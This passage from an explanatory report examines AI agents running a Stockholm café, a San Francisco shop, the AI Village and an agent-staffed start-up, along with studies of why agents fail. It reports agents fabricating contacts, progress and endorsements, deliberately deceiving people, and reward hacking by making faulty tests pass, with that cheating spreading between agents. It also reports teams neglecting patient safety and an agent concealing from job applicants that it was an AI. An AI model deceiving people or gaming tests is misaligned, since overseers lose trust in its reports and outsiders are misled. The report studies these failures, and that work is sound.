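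Mona also hired sensibly. About 30 people applied to be a barista, some with doctorates, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona favoured applicants who could make good coffee, and one of the two it hired, Kajetan Grzelczak, had four years' experience. Unlike Luna, Mona was open about being an AI, and the first line of its advertisement said that an AI was doing the hiring.

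Mona found some unusual sources of income. One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* mentions an event that Mona ran at a loss for exposure.

Everyday ordering went much worse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 disposable gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a "Hall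 of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

Bread was a more ordinary problem, and probably a more damaging one. On some days Mona ordered too much, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the limited context window, since Mona lost track of old orders once they dropped out of it. That could explain the napkins and gloves, but not the eggs, where Mona was wrong about what the kitchen could do.

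### A boom and a failure in the same month

In articles published three days apart in mid-May, PYMNTS reported that business at the café had boomed, and Landymore reported that the agent was driving it out of business. Both used accurate figures, but PYMNTS looked at sales and Landymore looked at how fast the money was running out. Landymore's figures came from an Associated Press report, which PBS also carried. The table shows them alongside later figures.

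| When | Sales | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| First 14 days | Over $4,000 | Not given |
| Mid-April to early May | Over $5,700 | Under $5,000 of about $21,000 |
| June | Not given | 18,486 of 300,000 kronor (about $1,700 of $28,000) |
| November | Under ten purchases on most days | Not given |

"Boomed" overstates how well the café did. If the $4,000 includes the free-coffee and pastry deals, those deals made up nearly a third of it. Neither was likely to bring in money every fortnight, and the café still owed up to 300 prepaid coffees.

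It was also too early to call the café a failure. Cafés spend heavily before they open, and much of Mona's budget went on one-off costs. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the same money, it made up about four-fifths of the $16,000 spent by early May, and landlords normally return deposits. Buying 6,000 napkins was silly, but it did not use up most of the budget.

The café's later figures are harder to excuse. Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited in June and found 94% of the money gone. The starting sum on the café's screen was larger than the one in May, perhaps because Andon Labs had added money or the two reports counted it differently. The café lost another 715 kronor that morning. Most of the menu was unavailable, and Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns.

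By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. Grzelczak found the new manager much more demanding. It checked stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. It took advice on small things. When he asked for a sandwich fridge, it compared prices and bought a cheaper cold plate. It agreed to stop having sandwiches made in advance after he pointed out that they spoiled before they sold. But it also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

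The November figures from Tuutti look no better. On most days there were fewer than ten purchases, and model fees often matched sales. The café had taken roughly $195 a day in its first two weeks, excluding the two special deals. If each purchase in November was worth $10, ten of them would bring in about half that. The comparison is crude because nobody has published the café's average sale, but it suggests that trade had fallen a long way since the spring. By November, the cost of opening no longer explained the café's losses.

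A cheaper model would reduce the fees, but it wouldn't make a café with ten customers a day profitable, because the café also has to pay for rent, ingredients and baristas.

### The people in the experiment

Luna and Mona choose the staff but do not legally employ them. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Market's workers have contracts with Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. The company says that "for now" nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection.

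These protections address the most obvious danger, that an agent that can't remember its bread order might also forget to pay a worker. They help less with the experience of working for an AI manager. PYMNTS notes that Mona manages the baristas over Slack around the clock. NDTV's *From Hiring Baristas To Creating Menu, This Stockholm Cafe Is Completely Run* reports that Grzelczak considers his salary good but has a complaint about his rights at work.

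The staff know they work for an AI, but Willison's objection concerns people who never agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for the outdoor seating permit with a sketch it had generated without seeing the street, and the police sent it back for revision. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison considers it unethical to take up people's time like this and argues that a human should approve any action that affects outsiders.

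Andon Labs could still observe strange behaviour with such approval in place, although it could object that approval would remove much of what it wants to observe. A person approved every purchase in Project Vend, and the agents there still behaved strangely in plenty of ways. If someone had quickly checked the sketch, the police would have had less work, and the log would still have recorded what Mona tried to send. Luna's silence in job interviews about being an AI is harder to defend, because candidates were deciding whether to work for it without knowing what it was.

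Newser quotes Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asking who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the baristas, so it would presumably be responsible. In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), Karakaya also warns that mistakes can hurt people if the organisation around the agent isn't set up to notice them. The baristas noticed the problem with the eggs because it was obvious, but they might not notice if an agent had misread the storage instructions for a delivery of ham.

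### What can one shop show?

Many small shops and cafés lose money under human managers too. Andon Labs has one shop in San Francisco and one café in Stockholm, but no human-run businesses with the same premises, budget and opening date to compare them with, so we can't tell how much of either loss is due to the agent. Comparing each with a single human-run business wouldn't be enough, because that business's manager might be unusually good or lucky.

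Some of the possible causes were outside the agents' control. Andon Labs chose both premises. It also decided that customers in San Francisco must pay by telephone, which is slow and may put people off. The shop's lead attendant told Axios that the staff weren't pushing sales (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). A poor location could explain quiet days in Stockholm, where the coffee trade is competitive, but it is a less convincing explanation in San Francisco if SFGate is right about the foot traffic. A bad concept in San Francisco would be Luna's own mistake, since Luna invented the concept and bought the candles.

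Mona's instructions may also have been part of the problem. Artem Yatsenko, a Ukrainian restaurateur quoted by InternetUA, thinks the problem was that Mona was told to run a café without normal limits, not that Mona was stupid. This is plausible, because Claudius did better in Project Vend after Anthropic made it follow procedures. Andon Labs could easily test this by giving Mona a stock list, a weekly spending limit and a list of the kitchen equipment. However, a competent human manager would probably ask for these things or write them down in the first week.

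Changing the model midway makes the café's history harder to interpret. Gemini ran the café while it was new and in the news, and GPT-5.5 took over when it was nearly out of money, so poor sales in the summer would not show that GPT-5.5 was the worse manager. In August, Andon Market was still using Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had released more capable models by then, so its results can't show what the best agents of late 2026 would do.

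Publicity also makes sales hard to interpret. Andon Market's website advertises the shop's coverage in The New York Times. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the opening, Luna admitted that some customers came only out of curiosity and that quality would have to bring them back. An ordinary new gift shop would not get this free advertising, so early sales probably made both agents look better than they were. The café's decline between May and November is consistent with the novelty wearing off, but winter weather and missing buns could also have caused it.

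People also helped. Clerks ignored bad instructions, baristas explained about the eggs, and a woman from Andon Labs who lives near the café occasionally dealt with the register and technical problems. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes, because the businesses did badly even though people corrected some of the mistakes. These cases don't show how an agent would do alone.

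Much of the evidence is anecdotal, and the anecdotes change as journalists retell them. Nextgov/FCW reports that Mona booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. In InternetUA's version, Mona told a barista about a nonexistent event for 150 people. These are different faults, and a researcher would want the logs before deciding which had happened. InternetUA's article is from November but presents sales figures from early May as current.

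Andon Labs' answer to much of this is that it runs real businesses to document how agents fail, not to earn money. Hanna Petersson told the news agency AFP, in a report printed by The Express Tribune (2026), that the company also wants to find out what ethical questions arise before AI employers become common. Lukas Petersson also wants to show the public that AI systems are more than chatbots. One shop is quite useful for these purposes, because a single case is enough to establish that an agent can get a permit and hire a competent barista, or that it may hide what it is from a job applicant. A real shop can also reveal problems that nobody would have thought to put in a simulation, such as the exploding eggs.

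The answer is less convincing as a defence of the agents, because although Andon Labs may not care about profit, it told both Luna and Mona to make one, and neither has. The company also stands to gain from attention, since it sells tests to AI developers. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. That seems too harsh, given how much embarrassing detail Andon Labs has published about its own agents, though such details also get the shop into the news.

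In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents. Andon Labs built it partly to observe many more cases than it could run itself, which would make it easier to tell typical failures from odd ones. It would still be hard to judge the agents' skill as managers without comparable businesses run by human managers, and owners who volunteer to hand over their companies may not be typical.

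## What happens in organisations run mostly by AI agents?

In an autonomous organisation, AI agents make the decisions and people only assist. Andon Labs' shop and café come close, but each has one AI manager and a human staff. Other experiments replace the staff with agents too, so agents work mostly with each other.

Andon Labs wants to build a safe organisation run mostly by AI agents because it considers safety through human supervision "a mirage", according to *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the investor Y Combinator. Others want to see what agents do when nobody has prepared the work for them. *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay by a donor who gave that project $100,000, calls the project a "qualitative benchmark" of how agents behave in the real world. The interest is also commercial, since companies hope that agents will delegate to one another and review one another's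 work, as Kozobarich points out in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

### The AI Village

The non-profit Sage has run the AI Village in public since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, an email account and access to a group chat. It looks at a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and gets a new screenshot. About every 40 actions, it writes down what to remember and starts afresh with those notes.

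Sage usually sets the agents in the AI Village a new goal each week. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, by June 2026 more than 15 agents were working four hours every weekday, at a cost of about $10,000 a month. The organisers typically sent only one to four messages a week to steer them. They make agents ask for approval before contacting strangers, because agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them. Willison wanted this kind of safeguard for the Stockholm café.

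The Village's first goal was to raise money for charity. Four agents raised $1,984 in 38 days, according to AI Digest, the website that hosts the Village. (Claude models write the site's summaries, which may contain mistakes.) When Sage repeated the goal in 2026 with much more capable models and a similar number of hours, the agents raised $510.

AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop in money raised mainly to changes in the audience. In 2025, people following the project could join the chat, help the agents and donate. By 2026, Sage had closed the chat to them, an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty, and the agents did most of their promotion on sites for other AI agents. The organisers found the video and several websites that the agents produced in 2026 more impressive than the previous year's work.

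Attendance at live events fell too. In 2025 the agents aimed to bring 100 people to a San Francisco park to hear a story the agents had written, and 23 came. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* reports that 15 people came to a showcase in June 2026, although more than 70 had signed up.

The agents prepared well for the showcase. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a mistake in the address before it reached the flyers. Claude Fable 5 tested the materials by imagining a shy guest who wouldn't ask for help, and found several places where that guest would get stuck. A human organiser signed the rental agreement and did the shopping.

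On the night, Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its cue because it was writing its notes, and Kimi K2.6 stalled twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents each confidently gave a different wrong answer.

Donations and attendance depend heavily on public interest, so these results don't show that the agents got worse. Other goals show the quality of the work more clearly. In September 2025 the agents designed a psychology experiment that needed 126 participants. They recruited 39, then discovered that they had left out the difference between groups that the experiment was supposed to test.

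### Imaginary contacts and real websites

Agents in the Village often reported things that weren't true. While planning the 2025 event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. The other agents believed it and lost more than eight hours to it, according to Sage's review of 2025 on the AI Village blog.

False claims could also grow over time. The agents built a website that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents recorded the rejection as evidence that the site was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other people that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people.

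Sage searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception. It found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. In other cases, agents made self-serving false claims with no sign of intent to deceive, perhaps because they had forgotten that a placeholder was invented. Both kinds of false claim can mislead the people who receive them, such as a charity reading an agent's email.

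Agents also duplicated each other's work. AI Digest describes a day in early 2026 when about nine agents started writing the same piece of shared website code. At the June showcase, two agents separately wrote the same one-page guide for helpers.

Ordinary websites caused trouble throughout, at first because agents struggled to operate them and later because the sites blocked them. In a 2025 contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place, and it blamed faulty software. The agents later found that they couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* reports that in 2026 Reddit, Hacker News and the games site itch.io all blocked GPT-5.5, which refused to get around the blocks.

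Newer models were also better in other ways. Sage's review found that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habits of abandoning goals and imagining resources. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

GPT-5.5 was even more careful. It repeatedly caught other agents' errors and readily gave up a job that someone else was already doing. From July 2026 it worked on a daily puzzle meant to attract regular players. It published more than 300 versions and warned colleagues not to count its own test visits as players. It largely avoided the failures of 2025 but missed its goal. Four months later, the puzzle's player numbers were still mostly in single digits, and 57% of GPT-5.5's actions were pauses.

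### A start-up staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something similar as a business for his podcast, *Shell Game*. He told Scientific American that all his co-founders and employees at the start-up, HurumoAI, were AI agents. Ratliff was in charge, so the company was not fully autonomous. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025) reports that he built the agents on a commercial platform, Lindy.AI. The agents could use email, Slack, text messages and the phone.

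HurumoAI developed Sloth Surf, an app that procrastinates online on its user's behalf. According to GOTO Copenhagen's *Among the Agents*, the team launched a product, hired one human employee and tried to raise money. By May 2026 the company had some users but no revenue, according to Rock-Torcivia's *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (2026).

Ratliff's AI employees reported progress on work they hadn't done. "It was all made up," he wrote, in an article quoted by Futurism. They also tended to keep talking. A joke about a company outing set off more than 150 messages in two hours, which used up $30 of credit.

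A likely reason is that each message prompts another agent to reply, and the agents have no signal that the conversation has served its purpose. Ratliff discussed the need for "stop conditions" on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The agents in Project Vend and the Village had the same problem. Those in Project Vend talked through the night, and in the Village a suggestion for a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes into a plan for buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones.

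HurumoAI is weaker evidence than the Village, which publishes its logs. The HurumoAI story comes mostly from Ratliff, who was making a podcast and had good reason to choose the funniest incidents.

### Four radio stations

Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes another kind of autonomous business, in which a single agent ran each station. Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each received $20 and the same instructions to develop a radio personality and make a profit. They chose the music, planned the programmes and managed the money.

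The four stations took in a few hundred dollars in total over about six months, according to Barrett Media (2026). Gemini found the only real sponsor, which paid $45. Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air.

Radio Online's *AI Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* reports that Andon Labs has since given the stations email and tools for managing longer tasks. If they had no email before that, its absence would help explain why they found few sponsors. The differences between the stations may reflect the models' characters, but chance could also have contributed, since each model ran only one station.

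### When safety is nobody's job

None of these organisations had a comparison group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model and doing the same jobs. A manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each of the eight coders. The coders shared a folder but could not message each other.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The goals were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

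No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew about both goals and had to choose how to balance them.

Teams gave more weight to the budget than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

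The pattern changed on a second task, a news recommender that had to weigh readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model that works safely in a team on one task may not do so on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient records, to discover that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it after discovering the harm. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, a drop of about 84%.

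That calculation may be biased because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which identified the behaviours by reading the agents' transcripts, already knew how well each program had performed. It did have to support each positive finding with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The tests of remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the team and measured the result. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the teams' average sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a safety specification written by the manager brought the gain to 32 points. This combination was the most reliable remedy on both programming jobs, and it worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

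Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system helped, but some more obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but having agents review each other's code did not close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't work either.

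The study tested only Claude models. It also assumes that the single agent strikes the right balance between safety and cost, which is easy to accept when the cheaper choice leaves patients to die.

### How cheating spreads

Colleagues can also lead an agent to break rules that it would follow alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by adding a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

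Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' latest code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Catching cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows them how to get past the faulty test.

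Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first of two problems, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was only 12%.

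Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On the second problem, no agent cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions, so cheating doesn't spread on every task.

Warnings worked better if they came before the earlier cheat was marked as accepted. In a smaller team, an honest agent named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

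The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Every problem was a programming task with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A company with sound tests would give its agents less reason to cheat.

### Is it the models or the team?

Both studies compared agents running on the same model, so the way a team works can clearly cause failures by itself, and a very small change can be enough. In Vaid's first team experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the opening round, before there was any cheat to copy. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

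The choice of model also matters, but a model that resists bad influence in one setting doesn't always resist it in others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, it was more willing to switch off a required software test when more of its teammates were in favour.

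The crudest failures in the Village became rarer as newer models arrived, which suggests that they came mainly from the models. Sage also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness for four months and noticed no major difference. However, the Village usually has only one copy of each model, so some failures may come from that copy's accumulated notes rather than from the model itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had recorded so many supposed bugs that it was primed to find more, and a fresh copy might not have been.

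Single-agent tests would not have shown the spread of o3's imaginary contact list, but they may still be a fair guide to how much a team gets done. When Sage gave a Village goal to one agent working alone, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. One exception was a gaming contest, where agents that copied their rivals' choice of games scored higher than they would have alone.

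Some of the problems with teams look easy to fix. A company can put one agent in charge of safety, or withhold the accepted label until code passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. Neither change would have brought players to GPT-5.5's puzzle or donors to the 2026 fundraiser, where the agents' main difficulty was getting people's attention.

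## Why do agents that do well on clean tasks fail on messy ones?

These failures may come from the model, its harness, its instructions or the way jobs are put together. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and few researchers have tested them against each other. Much of the most careful evidence comes from small artificial tasks, so applying it to a real workplace such as a café takes some guesswork.

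### Small errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the job. The chance of success is then pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But if it catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and it completes the same job about 90% of the time.

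The speed of feedback could explain part of the difference between clean and messy tasks of the same length. A programmer can run tests and discover a mistake within seconds, whereas a café manager who orders too little bread finds out the next day. The same agent might catch most of its errors when programming but few when ordering bread. When Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs, they found that newer agents had become much better at adapting to mistakes. The agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to search for information.

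The formula also gives the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, ln(0.5) / ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gain in accuracy can look trivial on a short test but make much longer jobs possible.

Sinha and colleagues then checked whether accuracy stays constant from step to step. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one more word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on.

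To find out why, the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. GPT-5, a reasoning model, could add up more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

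Simple slips like these therefore probably explain fewer of the failures of today's agents, which normally reason before acting. The formula is also too pessimistic for a shop, where a late bread order stops sandwich sales for a day but doesn't ruin the business. False beliefs are more dangerous because an agent can write one down and base its work on it for weeks, as the agents in the AI Village did when they recorded a charity's rejection as an endorsement.

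### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of accumulating errors to METR's time horizons. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task:

success = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

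Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he made no formal comparison.

The model fits people less well than it fits agents. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may be better than agents at repairing early mistakes. The result could also come from averaging people of different ability.

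Hamilton (2026) then tried a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, so Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). He estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

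The change matters most when agents must be highly reliable. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour can do 52-second tasks with 99% reliability if its failure rate is constant, but only tasks of about three seconds if k is 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

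Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. A falling rate would suggest that agents are most likely to go wrong early, perhaps by misunderstanding the job. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 49% on one-hour tasks and 46% on two-hour tasks. The curve drops quickly and then flattens, even though the failure rate is constant within each task.

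Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Each task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

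A longer job can make each step harder, as well as giving the agent more chances to fail. When Zhao set the second half of the chain as a fresh task with the correct starting value, the error rate returned to roughly the level of a short task. A company could split up its agents' work in the same way, but only if someone can check the result at the halfway point, which is easy with arithmetic but hard with a plan for a shop.

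These were small models doing sums, so the size of the effect may be quite different for leading agents doing real work. Length also can't be the whole explanation, because Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks even after adjusting for how long the tasks take humans.

### Did the café manager run out of memory?

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the café's odd orders on Mona's limited context window, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). That would explain the 6,000 napkins only if Mona bought them in several orders, and the article doesn't say whether it did.

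Andon Labs' own paper on Vending-Bench seems to contradict this, since Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns on the benchmark.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different problems. The paper examined whether agents fail because they have more and more text to read. Hanna Petersson described the loss of the oldest messages, which starts once the context window is full and the text stops growing.

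An agent can have both problems, and fixing one may worsen the other. A larger window keeps more old orders in view but also gives the agent more to sift through, which may explain why agents with larger windows did worse in one of the paper's experiments.

Written notes should help with both, but only if the agent reads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each simulated day and never reread them. The person who played the same game used the notepad for things worth looking up, such as suppliers' addresses and account numbers. In San Francisco, Luna lost track of its attendance policy until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory. In such cases the agent has the information but doesn't recognise when to look it up.

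During the first week of stocking, Mona ordered eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs' account quoted by Willison. Forgetting can't explain the order, because there was little to forget by then. Tuutti found in November that GPT-5.5's closer stock control did not make the café profitable.

### What training rewards

Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This is easiest when a program can calculate the score. Ord noted that a program could score all of METR's tasks, and that reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. If so, automatic scoring makes a task convenient for both benchmarks and training, and agents get far more practice at clean work than at messy work.

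This explanation fits agents' strength in programming and their weakness in work that depends on other people. But the evidence is circumstantial, because AI companies publish little about which tasks they train on. Models can also learn programming from large amounts of existing code, which would produce the same pattern without any reinforcement learning.

Agents' steep gains on the Remote Labor Index in 2026 also complicate the argument, because no simple program can tell whether a client would accept a freelance project such as an animation. Either skills learned on clean tasks carry over to other work, or developers have found ways to reward work that is hard to check, perhaps by having another model judge it. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model, one on automatically scored tasks and the other on messy jobs judged by people, and then testing both on new messy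 jobs.

Models also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like helpful and agreeable answers. This training prepares a model poorly for running a shop, where it sometimes has to say no. It is consistent with Claudius's discounts, its AI chief executive's leniency, and the way the leading models gave in to threats in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Claudius turned down $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks. A wish to please doesn't explain this, since agreeing would have pleased the customer and made money. It also doesn't explain why several models refused refunds and lied to suppliers in the simulated vending business. A model may be more accommodating to an employee chatting on Slack than to a stranger emailing a complaint, because the employee is more like the users it has learned to serve. Researchers could test this by sending an agent the same discount request from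 an employee on Slack and from a stranger by email.

An agent's skill may matter more than its bargaining style. In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices, but telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

### Missing facts and missing initiative

Agents often lack information that everyone around them has. A 2025 essay for Epoch AI uses email as an example. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and the best agents at the time had a time horizon of roughly an hour, yet people still wrote their own. Its author went through some emails received over the previous year and asked what had prevented an AI from answering them. To reply to a message about a possible job, the AI would have needed to know whether the author wanted the job and when they were free. To follow up on a project, it would have needed to know what the author and the other person had said when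 they last talked.

A capable person who had just joined the organisation would have failed too. Some comparisons between agents and people are therefore unfair, because the people have had years to learn how the organisation works. METR's outside contractors were also far slower than a project's regular maintainers. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval's office tasks when OpenAI removed context from the instructions, so missing information lowers an agent's performance.

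A new café manager, though, would see on the first day that there was no stove, and could ask the baristas about anything less obvious. Mona couldn't see the kitchen, but it could have asked on Slack. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the leading models were usually good at getting facts from teammates, but asking is probably harder when nothing in the task suggests that a fact is missing.

Some context is also hard to supply, however good the model is. Epoch AI's essay points out that an AI handling all of someone's email might need recordings of their in-person conversations, which would raise privacy and security problems.

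A related complaint is that agents lack initiative. A model produces nothing until its harness calls it, and much of its training consists of answering requests, so it may not start work that nobody has asked for. Luna's slowness to act on an employee's lateness may be an example. Backlund and Petersson found another when they removed the $2 daily fee from the vending simulation. This should have made the business easier to run, but GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck repeatedly skipping to the next day.

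GPT-4o mini is an old model, and other agents have shown plenty of initiative. Mona did much of the work of setting up the café from a few short instructions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents that failed to act usually hadn't noticed the need. Working in a team can make this worse, since each agent may leave a problem to another.

A harness can easily prompt an agent every morning to look for problems. A reminder to check the attendance rules would have helped Luna more, but only someone who had foreseen the problem would have written it.

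### Is the harness to blame?

Some of the researchers and businesspeople quoted earlier think agents would do much better with suitable tools, clear procedures and regular feedback. There is good evidence that these things matter. GPT-4's score on one set of programming problems varied tenfold depending on the harness, and Claudius did better once it had procedures to follow. Sinha and colleagues made their models less likely to repeat past errors just by hiding earlier turns, which any harness could do.

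Harnesses can also make failures worse. The original vending simulation prompted agents to carry on after they had given up, whereas a human employee could have phoned someone for help.

But better equipment doesn't always improve an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.5 failed nearly all the freelance projects even with more time and software, and changing its harness in the AI Village made no major difference. The wide spread of balances on Vending-Bench 2 also reflects differences between the models, although the harness may suit some of them better than others.

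A better harness can also make it unclear how much of the job the agent is doing. Suppose Andon Labs gave Mona a list of the kitchen's equipment, a spending limit and a daily reminder of the bakery's deadline. Mona would make fewer mistakes, but a person would have done part of the manager's work and made the task cleaner. That would be worthwhile if the same lists and rules worked in a thousand cafés, but if every new problem needed another rule, the café would still need a human manager.

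### One weak link in a bundle of tasks

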